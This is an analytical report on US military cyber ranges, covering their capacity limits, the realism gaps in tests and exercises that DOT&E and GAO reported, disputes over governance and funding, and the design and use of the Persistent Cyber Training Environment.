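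Suppose a range has four test beds, and each event occupies one of them for four weeks, two for play and two for setup and wiping. The range can hold 52 events a year. If automation halves the setup and wiping time, each event takes three weeks and the same test beds can hold about 69. Matching that by adding hardware would take one and a third more test beds. Stored templates raise capacity in the same way, and the Persistent Cyber Training Environment later relied on them.

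The gain disappears if the range is short of something other than machines. Orlando's staff reported in 2016 that customers came mainly for expertise and help with events, and that the typical customer did not need ordinary computing. A range with 12 specialists, for example, would have about 2,600 working days of their time a year. If each event took 50 of those days, the range could hold about 52 events a year however many test beds it owned. Getting a signature a month earlier would shorten the calendar but not the 50 days. Automation helps only where it takes over work that specialists do by hand. Garg, Boualouache and colleagues reviewed 107 publications in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution* and found that many exercises remained static and labor-intensive, which suggests that there was still plenty of manual work to remove.

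Secure rooms also limit the number of exercises. A two-week exercise fills its room for two weeks even if software builds the network overnight, so one room can host at most 26 a year. Participants can connect from their own bases instead, as thousands did for exercises that Orlando supported, but only if those bases have rooms cleared to the same level.

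## What the ranges could not reproduce

Faster preparation allows more events, but unrealistic events can mislead the people who take part. Defenders who have faced only weak attackers may wrongly think they are ready. A weapon that survives a two-day test may not survive an attacker who has six months. Testers have complained about the realism of five parts of an event: the copy of the target network, the ordinary traffic and users on it, the opponent, the defenders, and the instruments that record what happened.

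Most of the public evidence comes from DOT&E's annual reports, and much of it concerns exercises on the military's live networks. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that only one of the 49 assessments in fiscal 2022 was a range event. The findings are still relevant to ranges, because ranges depend on the same red teams and can safely host the kind of attack that commanders refused to allow on live networks.

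### The target network

Much of a weapon's network is very different from an office network. Aircraft and vehicles pass commands over data buses, shared wiring that does not use the internet's protocols. Ships may run their engines and fire suppression through industrial control systems. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E had three laboratories help it test four common control systems, and it planned to share the resulting test environments and virtual copies with the ranges. Two years later, DOT&E still wanted test procedures for the small computers inside such systems, and some of that year's operational tests suffered because testers lacked the tools and expertise for equipment that does not use internet protocols. For GAO's 2018 review of weapon cybersecurity, officials said that program offices might not know which control systems their weapons contained, which would leave range staff unable to copy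 them.

A range built entirely from virtual machines also cannot reproduce attacks delivered by radio, because it has no antenna for them to enter through. In fiscal 2022, fairly simple attacks of this kind showed that an adversary could cause major disruptions to missions, and DOT&E reported critical disruptions from such attacks again the next year.

Contracts and ownership kept testers from attacking other parts. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. The department was also moving classified data to commercial clouds under contracts that did not let it test the vendors' infrastructure independently. DOT&E began planning assessments with Amazon Web Services, but in a joint assessment the vendor keeps some control over what the testers see.

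Copies also go out of date. One program was supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E found differences between software in systems under test and software already in the field. Copies of enemy networks are harder to keep current because they rest on intelligence and the enemy can change the original without notice.

Ranges seem to reproduce real systems better when the systems' owners help. For Talisman Saber 17, a US-Australian exercise, the Joint Staff supplied a representative command-and-control environment, and the participating teams called the chance to work with joint and allied forces invaluable. DOT&E had helped pay for the event, so it was not a neutral judge.

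### Ordinary traffic and users

Attackers can hide in ordinary network activity. In fiscal 2015, most of the red teams' break-ins used software already on the network, such as administrators' tools. By fiscal 2017, defenders were detecting red teams much more often when the teams had to bring in unauthorized tools. A range that simulates people reading the news but not administrators running scripts would therefore make the red teams' preferred method too easy to spot.

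Real networks are also full of faults. GAO described a warning system that correctly flagged a test team's activity, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red. In another test, the attackers rebooted a system to simulate a denial-of-service attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Range engineers remove faults like these during rehearsals. To train people for real networks, they would have to put some back and include users who have learned to ignore them.

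Network size was another limit. The successful defenses that DOT&E saw up to fiscal 2017 were on small networks, typically with at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams easily moved undetected through the Air Force's network of about 800,000 users. Even after its 2016 upgrade, the Orlando range could imitate only about 250,000 machines. Defending a range network of a few hundred machines is therefore easier than defending a network the size of the Air Force's.

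### A capable opponent

DOT&E's longest-running complaint is that the opponent in exercises is too weak. In fiscal 2015, it reported that the officials in charge of exercises seldom allowed cyberattacks on the scale an advanced adversary would use. They also often refused to let the opposing side launch simulated strikes based on information its hackers had stolen. DOT&E thought this was because a serious cyberattack might keep a major exercise from meeting its many other training goals.

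The worry is reasonable, since a headquarters that loses its network on the first morning of a five-day exercise may learn little else that week. But the same reasoning applies to every exercise, so the staff never practice working through an attack. DOT&E repeated the complaint in fiscal 2016. In fiscal 2022, ten years after the order that required realistic cyber conditions, it found that most exercises included some cyber opponent but seldom allowed the effects that would put real stress on commanders and defenders.

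Ranges could fill this gap, and in 2015 DOT&E urged commands to ask the joint range body for environments where they could demonstrate effects too dangerous for live networks. But the ranges would have needed red teams, which were already overworked and losing members to both private companies and the Cyber Mission Force. The teams had little time to learn new tools and had trouble buying advanced ones through normal procurement. In one exercise, network defenses stopped the red team until DOT&E brought in tools from two specialist developers.

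In fiscal 2019, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a "widening gap" between red teams and the hackers of hostile states. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* described the teams as "stretched thin" in fiscal 2021. They most often lacked time on the network, tools, up-to-date techniques, realistic rules and a plan for a coherent campaign. The next year, DOT&E listed the lack of adequate cyber test capabilities among the department's persistent shortfalls, by which it mostly meant a shortage of people. Experienced operators were leaving for private employers offering high salaries and remote work. Those who stayed could not always imitate the most advanced adversaries, because the intelligence about those adversaries was too highly classified.

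Most tests and exercises lasted only a week or two, while a real attacker can prepare for months. From fiscal 2015, DOT&E paid for red teams to work for long periods on the networks of commands that agreed to it. Outside any exercise, one team found an important weakness in networks that supported Pacific Command, and then checked that the command had fixed it. By fiscal 2021 the program covered six commands, but it was so short of planners and operators that DOT&E called the work more "part-time" than persistent.

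Good results against a weak opponent are hard to interpret. In fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more commands could not break into the headquarters network, or could not move around it after receiving access. DOT&E credited the commands with strengthening their networks. The commands probably did so against low- and mid-level threats, since the same red teams routinely got into other networks. But the result is little evidence that the networks could stop an attacker who is better than the red team. Successful break-ins are easier to interpret, because if a tired team with ordinary tools can get in, a stronger one can too.

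Many commands made their exercises more realistic in fiscal 2023, with Indo-Pacific Command leading a move from general training to rehearsals of actual missions. This addressed part of DOT&E's complaint, but it also increased demand for red teams.

### Defenders who respond

Tests of offensive cyber tools, meaning software for breaking into or disrupting an enemy's systems, need someone defending the target. In its fiscal 2017 review, DOT&E noted that most of the services' tests of these tools had nobody defending or even maintaining the target. Defenders affect how long an attack lasts. A tool that disables a server for a week on an unattended range might disable it for only ten minutes if an administrator has a good backup.

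In fiscal 2020, testers assessed or watched demonstrations at seven offensive cyber events. DOT&E concluded that realistic testing was not routine or rigorous enough to give commanders confidence in the tools, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools*. Testers needed better access to experts and to intelligence about targets, red teams able to act as a strong state's defenders, and ranges for attacks delivered by radio. In fiscal 2021 and 2022, DOT&E reported that it was supporting realistic tests of a few important tools, while the Defense Department developed many more without a formal operational test.

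Developers were in a hurry, with some reason. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, since the enemy might at any time fix the flaw a tool exploits. If a test takes as long to prepare as a major exercise, the tool could be useless before the test begins. The department would do better to keep target networks and defenders on standby than to build a new test for each tool. By fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E, a department instruction had brought the testing requirements for offensive tools into line with those for other weapons, but testers still needed money to imitate the opposing force.

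A live opponent also helps defenders in training. In spring 2015, three 15-member protection teams took a five-week course at Camp Dawson, West Virginia, that included simulated engagements against an opposing force. In early results from a DOT&E comparison that summer, teams that had trained together performed significantly better than teams that had not. DOT&E's summary includes no scores, and five weeks together would probably help a team whoever it faced, so the comparison is better evidence for team training than for live opponents. Most participants in DOT&E's range trials that year said that facing a live opponent and then reviewing the fight with that opponent was the best training they had received.

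### A record of what happened

To learn from an event, analysts have to match the attackers' actions with what the defenders saw and did. Much of this record comes from the red team, which will probably cut back on notes before attacks when it is short of people. In fiscal 2015, an almost nonstop schedule made it hard for cyber teams to deliver complete data and reports, which left defenders without the information they needed to fix their networks. In fiscal 2022, red teams were still recording their actions by hand, and DOT&E had set up a working group to automate the job. In that year's chapter on test resources, DOT&E also asked for secure storage, common data standards and faster analysis after each assessment.

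Testers also have to decide what is worth measuring. One Defense Department test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password means little, because an adversary who can wait for months does not care whether it takes hours or days. The effect on the mission is a better measure, but exercises often did not let testers observe it, so DOT&E estimated the likely damage from how far the red team had gotten. A range where the red team could complete its attacks would have tested these expert judgments.

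### What short tests miss

GAO's 2018 review gives the clearest account of how these limits affected weapons tests. Its auditors read reports of cyber tests on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017, covering at least one program from each service, and spoke to nine program offices. They found that nearly all the major programs operationally tested in those years had vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and controlled it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One program had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

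GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the department knew about were probably a small fraction of the total. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not list the others. They generally imitated attackers at the lower three of the department's four skill levels and left out industrial control systems and counterfeit parts. In some tests, they had to simulate the weapon's connections to other systems or do without them.

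The reasoning is sound, but GAO did not say how small the fraction was. One way to estimate it is a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams test the same system independently, each finds 20 vulnerabilities, and five appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of what the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all the vulnerabilities, the total is about 80 (20 × 20 / 5), and the two teams together have found only 35. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams look for the easiest flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. This method requires two red teams, and it was already hard to get one.

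Some program officials complained that the tests unrealistically favored the testers, who received more information and access than a real adversary would have and asked the program office for design details. Test organizations and National Security Agency officials replied that adversaries do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that a head start made up for the months of scouting a skilled attacker could do.

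The testers have the stronger case that a determined state could get in. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E noted numerous reports of thefts of unclassified data from defense contractors, so the designs were not safe from spies either. Testers needed no inside help for many of the worst findings, because they had looked up default passwords on the internet. But the officials had a point about what an individual result means. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access to the system, such as visitors touring a ship. A test that starts with inside access does not measure how hard it is to get that access, and a result of "one hour" does not predict how long a real attacker would need. Most of the dispute would go away if testers always stated what access they started with.

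### What testers were still asking for

In fiscal 2021, DOT&E traced some test shortfalls to the ranges' infrastructure. Because of these problems, it brought in the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report still asks for neutral and malicious traffic and scenarios for cyber operations. So that testers can try out offensive tools, it also asks for networks that represent the target, stand-ins for enemy systems and emulation of the opposing force. DOT&E softened its request only for digital copies of cyber forces' own systems. In fiscal 2024, it listed them among the resources testers would require, but a year later it wrote only that the department "may consider" them. The case for copies remains strong because weapons and networks in daily use are seldom free for testing. In fiscal 2022, this problem hampered assessments of the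 systems that carry nuclear orders.

DOT&E must comment on test resources every year and will always have something to ask for, so its repeated requests don't by themselves show ten years without progress. Its focus has also changed since 2015, when it was mostly worried about defenders who never faced a serious attack. Its recent requests are largely about Cyber Command's own new systems and weapons, which need a simulation of the whole battlefield to be tested.

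### What fidelity costs

Every improvement in realism takes staff time. If a faithful copy of an aircraft's data bus and a thinking opponent double the work on each event, the example range with 12 specialists can support 26 events a year instead of 52. Red teams are limited in the same way. A team that works without a break can cover about 25 two-week events a year, and a three-month campaign takes the place of six of them.

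Some of this cost can be spread over many events. DOT&E's long-running red teams could support weapons tests faster than ordinary teams because they already had permission to be on the networks and had mapped part of them. A stored copy of a ship's network also saves preparation for later events, as long as someone pays to keep it up to date.

Customers can also choose a less realistic range when they do not need the realism. A new protection team learning to read logs together does not need an exact copy of a warship. In its 2015 training trials, DOT&E found that an unclassified range was cheaper, easier to schedule and more available than a classified one for some of the protection teams' training. Moving that training off the classified ranges would free time there for events that depend on secret details.

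## Who governs and pays for the ranges

In 2014 no single office scheduled and paid for all four of the Defense Department's main ranges. One directorate of the Joint Staff was responsible for the Norfolk network and another for the Suffolk division. DISA sponsored the range in Stafford, and the Test Resource Management Center owned the one in Orlando. Each range had its own budget and calendar, which complicated moving an event from a crowded range to a cheaper one.

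Separate calendars slow down any customer who needs several ranges at once. If an exercise needs three ranges in the same week, and each is free in half of its weeks, all three will be free in only one week out of eight, assuming their calendars are unrelated. A single scheduler could move small events to open up a shared week, but separate schedulers have to negotiate those changes with each other.

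Separate budgets discourage spending that would help everyone. In 2015, for example, the ranges had no common library of stored environments. A range that built one for all four would have paid the whole cost, while customers of the other three got most of the savings.

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, a June 2012 Senate report found that the department had no comprehensive oversight or strategic planning for its cyber ranges. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2014 required the secretary of defense to review the existing ranges and adapt at least one of them for training cyber units.

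### A forum without a budget

The March 2014 charter of the department's joint range body made it the main forum for unifying the ranges, reducing duplication and making the best use of limited resources. Its five voting members were US Strategic Command, the two Joint Staff directorates, the Test Resource Management Center and DISA. Four of the five were responsible for a range.

Another 17 organizations took part without a vote, including the headquarters of the four services, DOT&E, the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. Strategic Command, then Cyber Command's parent headquarters, could represent it, but the services, which supplied the teams, had no equivalent representative.

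A working group was to meet monthly and a steering group of more senior officials quarterly. Anything they could not settle went to "the appropriate authority", which the charter did not name. Each range remained responsible for its own budget and event schedule, and members only had to tell the others about scheduling problems and shortfalls. If two customers wanted Orlando in the same month, the body could learn of the conflict but had no power to choose between them or buy a second set of machines.

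By 2015 the Defense Department also had a Cyber Investment Management Board, a Cyber Coordination Team, a Principal Cyber Advisor to the secretary and a "focal point" for ranges in the Pentagon's purchasing office. Each had some say over cyber policy or money, but none ran the four ranges.

### Four working days in June

In May 2014 Cyber Command drafted a list of what it needed from a range for rehearsing missions, developing tactics, training teams, testing and research. On June 5 it emailed officials at the four ranges to ask for comments by June 11. Only the Suffolk division replied in time. It suggested sorting the requirements into categories to remove duplicates, and adding three more for command-and-control systems.

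Officials at the Norfolk network told the auditors that they had misunderstood the request. They thought Cyber Command only wanted to check that the wording was general enough and that the requirements applied to environments the ranges maintained. The audit gives no explanation from Orlando or Stafford. Cyber Command issued the list on August 8 with comments from one of the four ranges.

The problem was not fixed until the following spring, while the audit was under way. The joint range body's requirements group sent Cyber Command written questions and met its specialists in late January 2015. On April 17 the group issued an assessment that sorted the requirements into seven categories and 40 subcategories, roughly as Suffolk had proposed ten months earlier. The assessment also distinguished capabilities the ranges already had from those they could develop fairly quickly and those that would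 need substantial new money. The group planned to update it twice a year.

The auditors counted this poor collaboration as one of two causes of the shortage. Cyber Command agreed that the finding was accurate at the time of the audit. The chairman of the joint range body disagreed, pointing to the many offices that took part in its meetings.

The episode is weak evidence about the cause of the shortage. Earlier comments might have let the ranges start work sooner, as the auditors argued, but the ranges still had no money for the larger items once the list was in order. The same organizations had also worked well together on individual exercises through regular planning conferences. Unlike the list of future needs, an exercise has a date and a sponsor, so someone notices at once if a range does not respond. The joint range body, then three months old, had not yet set up a routine for responding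 to such a list on behalf of all four ranges.

### The plan to rank competing users

The second cause, according to the auditors, was that nobody had a plan for deciding whose needs came first. The joint range body's process for collecting requirements did not explain how to rank them. A Pentagon study of range options might have addressed this, but its final report was still not out in August 2015.

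The auditors recommended that the chairman write and carry out a plan, with milestones, to rank users' requirements, settle conflicts between them, and deliver capability and capacity on time to both the Cyber Mission Force and weapons testers. The chairman agreed and enclosed a plan in the form of a one-page illustrated timeline. It showed his organization's work with Cyber Command on the requirements list, its attempts to get funding in the fiscal 2017 and 2018 budgets, and the gaps it hoped to close between fiscal 2017 and 2021.

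The auditors considered this only a partial answer because the timeline did not explain how the body would choose between users and set no specific milestones for delivering anything to them. They asked the chairman for further comments by January 19, 2016, and that request was still open when the audit was published.

The chairman objected, fairly, to what the auditors were asking him to do. He wrote that the audit had "inaccurately aggrandized" the scope of the charter, and he wanted the report to state that the ranges controlled their own budgets and schedules. The auditors declined because the report already discussed the department's budget for the four ranges. That was a poor reason, since the size of a budget does not show who can reallocate it. The statement he requested was the best short explanation of why the ranges did not act as one service.

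Still, a ranking rule does not require control of anyone's budget. The members could have agreed, for example, that a team facing a certification deadline goes ahead of a routine rehearsal, or that a test holding up a production decision goes ahead of both. Each range could then have applied the rule to its own calendar. The chairman's timeline did not include such a rule.

### Money that came before the requirements

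The chairman's other main objection, he wrote, was that the department had funded none of the requirements for training the Cyber Mission Force that his body had submitted to both of the department's higher cyber investment boards. He added that ranges alone could not train the force, which also needed buildings, connections, courses and scenarios.

Yet the department had decided in April 2013 to budget an extra $172.3 million for these same four ranges for fiscal 2014 through 2018. The money was meant to support more events, keep the Orlando range going after its transfer from DARPA, and pay for civilian staff. That is an average of about $34 million a year, or $8 million to $9 million per range.

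The two accounts are consistent because the department approved the $172.3 million eleven months before the joint range body had a charter and more than a year before Cyber Command drafted its list. The money could pay for more of what the ranges already did, but nobody had based the amount on the new requirements. The auditors accepted that the lack of funding directly limited what the ranges could do.

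The joint range body had asked for money, but it controlled none of the funding that arrived for training the force. The deputy secretary of defense funded the fiscal 2015 training platform at Suffolk, which was outside the four ranges. The next year, according to DOT&E, the department allocated separate funds for the Persistent Cyber Training Environment and for test ranges.

Fiscal 2017 was the first year of Army funding for the training environment, but Congress began it with a continuing resolution, which generally holds spending at the previous year's level and bars new programs. Nakasone (2017), then head of Army Cyber Command, told senators that this stopgap law had delayed the environment and made it more expensive.

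### Two executive agents

An executive agent is an official or organization that the secretary of defense makes responsible for a function across the department. In 2012, DOT&E proposed an executive agent for cyber ranges, along with improvements that led to more funding for the ranges, but the department made no decision about an agent. The Military.com article *Congress* (2014) reported that a House subcommittee took up the idea in May 2014 and proposed a single agent for both test and training ranges.

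The defense act for fiscal 2015, which became law in December 2014, created two executive agents for cyber ranges. Under the U.S. Code's *Executive agents for cyber test and training ranges*, the secretary of defense must name one senior official for test ranges and another for training ranges. Their duties include writing a joint plan every two years, keeping a complete list of ranges inside and outside government, and designing a way to connect ranges to one another. They also set priorities, enforce standards and certify all of the department's investments in cyber ranges. The law covers the joint range body's four ranges by name, though it uses a different name for the one in Stafford.

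| Duty under the law | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Name the two agents | April 18, 2015 | No one named by October 2015 |
| Choose a standard language for data on cyber events | June 1, 2015 | No agents yet in place to choose it |
| Set the agents' roles and authorities | December 19, 2015 | Deputy secretary signed them on March 8, 2016 |
| Write a joint plan for the ranges | Every two years | First plan still in draft in early 2017 |

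The last two entries come from *Addressing the Infrastructure Needs for Cybersecurity T&E* (Ferguson, 2017), a briefing by the test agent's deputy. The test agent was the easier one to appoint. The agent is the director of the Test Resource Management Center, which already ran the Orlando range, and a Department of Defense directive confirms the role. The center's organization chart in its *JMETC 101* (2023) still includes a post for the role.

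The Army's appointment is harder to date. In Defense News' *Army spearheading cyber persistent training environment* (2016), Ron Pontius, deputy to the head of Army Cyber Command, said that the deputy secretary had made the Army executive agent for training ranges within the past year. Ferguson's briefing also treats the Army as the agent. But the Army's budget papers for fiscal 2018 and 2019 called it only the "lead candidate service" for the job. That phrase may be left over from earlier papers, since budget offices often reuse text. More probably, the Army started doing the job in 2016 while the department was still writing the directive to formalize it. Ferguson listed that directive as a draft, and it was in force by February 2022, when an Air Force manual on cyber ranges cited it.

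The secretary of the Army is also responsible for the content of advanced cyber courses, under an assignment separate from the one for the ranges and set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Advanced Cyber Training Curricula* (2023).

### One agent or two

DOT&E opposed the split from the start. It often used ranges to test a system and train a team in the same event, and its *FY15 Cybersecurity* warned that two agents with separate responsibilities and incentives would make such events hard to hold on time. DOT&E wanted a single agent with authority over the money and staff of every range the department owned. A year later it added that this agent should be able to certify commercial ranges for military use.

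There is a reasonable case for having two agents. A single agent would have to come from either the testing side or the training side, and would be tempted to serve that side first. With two, each group of users has a senior official to argue for it. The law's bigger weakness is that neither agent can move money from one range to another. They can certify an investment or decline to, but the law did not give either of them what DOT&E had asked for.

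Early experience supported both sides. About half of the Orlando range's work in early 2017 was training, even though the test agent ran it, and Ferguson wrote that it had never turned down a training requirement. That claim has the same weakness as the one the joint range body's chairman made in 2015. Ferguson also reported that the test side needed a clear definition of what the training side wanted from the ranges, and was arranging a meeting with the Army to get one. The ranges had been slow to answer their main training customer in 2014, and three years later the largest range still lacked a usable list of training requirements.

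### How the split works inside one service

The Department of the Air Force manual assigns cyber training and testing to separate headquarters offices. One deals with the training agent and represents the Air Force on the Persistent Cyber Training Environment's executive board, and the other deals with the test agent. Air Combat Command plans the budget for the Air Force's cyber training ranges, while test ranges get their money through other channels. The Norfolk network, which has since moved from the Joint Staff to the Air Force, has its own budget line. The manual notes that testers and trainers may need the same investments and calls it "imperative" to avoid paying for them twice.

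Priority also depends on the range. On the Air Force's main cyber ranges, the lead command and the range's commander decide who goes first. On ranges that belong to the Major Range and Test Facility Base, the department's core group of test sites, a department-wide system applies and takes weapons programs' priorities into account. A protection team and a radar program that want the same week could be ranked differently at different ranges. Auditors found no written rule in 2015, and the current rules still do not provide the single ranking they asked for.

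Two of Cyber Command's other shared systems, a data platform and a command-and-control system, have a firmer arrangement for costs. The Department of Defense directive that names the test agent mainly covers the Air Force's role as executive agent for these two systems. It assigns 30 percent of their cost each to the Army, Navy and Air Force and 10 percent to the Marine Corps. The 2014 law on ranges has no such formula and only requires the secretary to make sure that the rest of the department gives the agents "appropriate support and resources".

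### Do the ranges duplicate one another?

GAO's 2025 review of military cyber organizations contains little about ranges. GAO sent questions to 134 organizations and then identified 360 more, because the Defense Department could not readily list everyone who conducts or supports cyber operations. Among support organizations, GAO looked only at offices that handle budgets, personnel, policy or training. It found possible overlap in the services' training courses and among the 23 providers that protect the networks of defense organizations. It recommended that the department consider merging some of the courses and some of the providers. The department agreed with both recommendations, neither of which concerns ranges.

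The review therefore provides no evidence that the department has too many ranges or the right number. However, if the review led the services to merge courses that teach the same skills, range staff would have fewer versions of the same practice network to build and maintain.

In 2014 Congress required a complete list of ranges, which is needed to determine whether they overlap. The Test Resource Management Center was still working through that list with the services in early 2017. The House Armed Services Committee has since proposed, for the fiscal 2027 defense act, a central repository of all types of test facilities nationwide, including those of universities and private companies.

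## How the Persistent Cyber Training Environment works

On the older ranges, staff built a network for each exercise and took it down afterward. The Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE) keeps the supporting website, accounts, stored scenarios and servers available all year. Teams can log on at any time and start from existing material, although the practice networks themselves are still temporary. Moorman's *A Platform for Cyber Mission Training* quotes Richard Haggerty, the Army colonel who managed the program in 2019, as saying that it was not technically correct to call PCTE an environment, because the Army was building a platform with a set of training tools.

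Although the environment is persistent, its servers can hold only a limited number of networks at once. In *Use Cases For Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE) Cyber Innovation Challenge #2*, a 2018 planning document, the system offers a team other dates if the range is full on the day the team wants.

### The parts

The U.S. Army's *Automated, Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Enabled Help Desk* (2025), a request for companies to improve PCTE's user support, contains the fullest technical description of the platform. PCTE runs mostly commercial software on government-managed servers in several data centers, and each installation has two parts. The control plane holds what users see, such as the training portal, chat and help desk. The event plane holds the range environments, which consist of virtual machines, containers (packaged programs that need less computing power than a virtual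 machine) and the simulated network links between them.

The Army put the control plane through formal security approval, but not the event plane. Users can therefore install outdated software or release live malware in their own environment, which would not be allowed on a shared military network. This is safe only if nothing can escape, so a firewall surrounds the event plane and its machines cannot reach the internet. U.S. Cyber Command's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) also included a plan for a red team certified by the National Security Agency to attack the platform itself in fiscal 2025.

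Users connect through a web browser, over the ordinary internet or a classified network, and sign in once. Their role determines what they can open. The platform works at three levels: unclassified, secret but releasable to US allies, and top secret.

Several accounts call PCTE cloud-based, and Moorman wrote in 2019 that the Army would host it on a "hybrid cloud". But in August 2025 the U.S. Army said that the platform's hardware did not use cloud storage or computing. The earlier writers may have meant only that the servers were remote.

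Public evidence on the other parts is uneven, so the table separates what technical documents and users describe from claims based on plans, vendors' statements or brief remarks by officials.

| Part | Better documented | Mostly promised or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Templates that other units can load | Exact copies of real networks |
| Scheduling | Staff approval of accounts and of resources for large events | Automatic checks of prerequisites and free dates |
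| Building | Network wizard, machine templates, cloning | Time saved by the newer drag-and-drop tool |
| Traffic | Simulated internet, office activity | Realistic administrators and remote users |
| Opponents | Live opponents, real malware | Software that reacts to the defenders |
| Scoring | Scores for guided labs, human graders for teams | Automated judgments of a team's readiness |

*Create and Host Cyber Competitions Using Preliminary Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE)* (Thompson, Bearden et al., 2020) gives the best hands-on account of the building tools. With money from the program, a University of Central Florida group used an early version for about a year and ran a hacking contest on it for eight university teams. A software wizard laid out the networks of three fictional countries, each with five servers and five workstations, and a simulated internet connected them to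 the attackers' machines. The group then deleted the parts of the simulated internet it didn't need, applied a stored template to each country's machines, and cloned the attackers' home machine for every participant.

According to Thompson and colleagues, a network made with these tools can be working in less than an hour. The group also had to choose the security flaws that contestants would exploit, mostly from a public database, and fit them to the technology each country was supposed to have. This took more thought, and the wizard could not help with it. DefenseScoop later reported on a simpler tool called Rapid Range, which lets users drag and drop the parts of a network into place, but its article does not give building times.

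The traffic on these networks was still fairly plain in late 2021. In DefenseScoop's *New contract will enable faster capability insertion for military cyber training*, officials describing version 4 said they wanted to add system administrators and remote connections to ordinary office activity such as sending email and moving files. Red teams like to hide among administrator activity and remote connections, so trainees were missing some of the hardest traffic to interpret. Better imitation of users and traffic was again among the improvements planned for fiscal 2026.

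The opponent can be a person or a program. Haggerty wanted a program that would use machine learning to respond to the defenders' actions. In DefenseScoop's *Cybercom's training platform adding more complexity for realistic scenarios*, written when PCTE was at version 7, a spokesperson said that Cyber Command had expanded its automated opposing force so that users could practice without people playing the enemy, but did not explain how the software chooses its moves. A program that replays a fixed attack is useful for a beginner's drill, but a team will learn to predict it after a few rounds.

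Some claims about the platform are advertising. Circadence, one of the first four main vendors, told Moorman that its game-like training raised retention of knowledge and skills to 75 percent, compared with 5 percent in a traditional classroom. The same two numbers appear in the "learning pyramid", a chart that has circulated among teachers for decades without traceable data, so they are not evidence about PCTE.

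### One exercise, step by step

The best-described use of the platform is Cyber Forge, an exercise the Navy designed and ran on a prototype in June 2019. Six teams of 10 to 15 people took part. Three teams worked at a laboratory in Maryland, and the others connected from Georgia, Texas and Hawaii. They had to find an intruder in the network of a fictional defense company.

In the 2018 plan, an exercise starts when a team leader sets training goals and searches the library. The leader can read other teams' ratings, and the system checks that the trainees have completed the prerequisites before it books a date. An exercise built to order starts instead with months of meetings between a sponsor and range staff about what to build. Cyber Forge fell between the two. No suitable scenario existed, so sailors wrote one, including the kind of intelligence they might see before a real mission, and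 built the network for it. They saved it as a template inside PCTE, where other units could download it.

The platform then ran a separate game for each team. C4ISRNET reported about 150 virtual machines in each game, or roughly 900 in all. Commercial tools could already copy a finished network many times. The template added a common way to keep that network and hand it to the next unit, which the older ranges lacked.

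According to the U.S. Army, each team then received its orders, introduced itself to the company and explained why it had come. Its members searched the network traffic for anything abnormal. By the fourth day one team had found suspicious activity, checked it with the network's owner and listed employees whose behavior needed explaining. Finally, the teams recommended repairs and briefed their superiors. A junior network analyst said the exercise showed him that he was not as good as he had thought. Jeff Tucker, who designed the scenario at a Navy cyber defense unit, said his teams had never before been able to practice a mission from start to finish. Most earlier exercises had been versions of capture the flag, which guided players through a series of questions.

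A member of the white cell graded each team from outside, while team leaders assessed their own people. Assessment was harder than in an exercise held in one building. A Navy chief petty officer told C4ISRNET that he could walk over to check on a team in the same room, but with a team in Georgia he had to hope that someone answered the phone or saw his message. Connecting people remotely reduces the need for travel and rooms, but it slows the assessors' work. Running six games at once also takes more assessors than running one.

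After a built-to-order event, range staff wipe the equipment, and the next customer may have to pay for much of the same work again. In the 2018 plan for PCTE, the white cell can save the state of an exercise for replay, and the trainees' comments stay with the scenario for the next team leader to read. The planners noted that a large exercise might produce a very large amount of stored data. A team that wants to start over can load a fresh copy of the template.

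The program's managers and vendors were on hand to fix problems during the Cyber Forge demonstration, so it does not show that a team could have done all this alone. Officials said in late 2021 that units that stayed inside the platform had most of the tools they needed and rarely had to call the program office.

### Kinds of training

U.S. Cyber Command's *Persistent Cyber Training Environment (PCTE)* lists four purposes for the platform: individual training to keep skills current, team certification, mission rehearsal and collective exercises.

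People can practice individually while teams use the same platform. *Cyber Anvil, persistent cyber training environment event, provides joint force training, evaluation* (Milord, 2019) describes a 72-hour trial in February 2019 where some participants learned to read captured network traffic while others hunted an adversary. The Army monitored how the software and servers performed as more teams joined. Much individual training now follows joint qualification requirements, the checklists that people must complete before they may use a particular cyber system. Cyber Command has also been moving the services' school courses onto the platform. SimSpace's chief technology officer said in 2019 that the aim was not to replace the schools, so these courses add demand on the same servers.

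For certification, teams need an agreed standard more than new scenarios. If two teams in different services face the same stored network and the same intruder, graders can compare them directly, which was difficult when each service trained differently.

In a rehearsal, by contrast, the team practices for one actual mission. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in 2020 members of the Cyber National Mission Force, whose units pursue specific foreign hackers, rehearsed on a virtual imitation of an adversary's network. Lieutenant General Stephen Fogarty, then head of Army Cyber Command, said that users could enter details of past operations and upload malware found during them. A separate trial that July connected PCTE to Cyber Command's data platform and command-and-control system, and a team hunted an intruder using tools it would have in a real operation.

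An Air Force squadron also used PCTE to test a new team structure, according to C4ISRNET's *The US Air Force is using a new cyber training platform*. The squadron was replacing the five specialized groups in its 39-person protection teams with two smaller elements, one for individual computers and one for the network. Such a test needs many repetitions under similar conditions, which a yearly exercise cannot provide.

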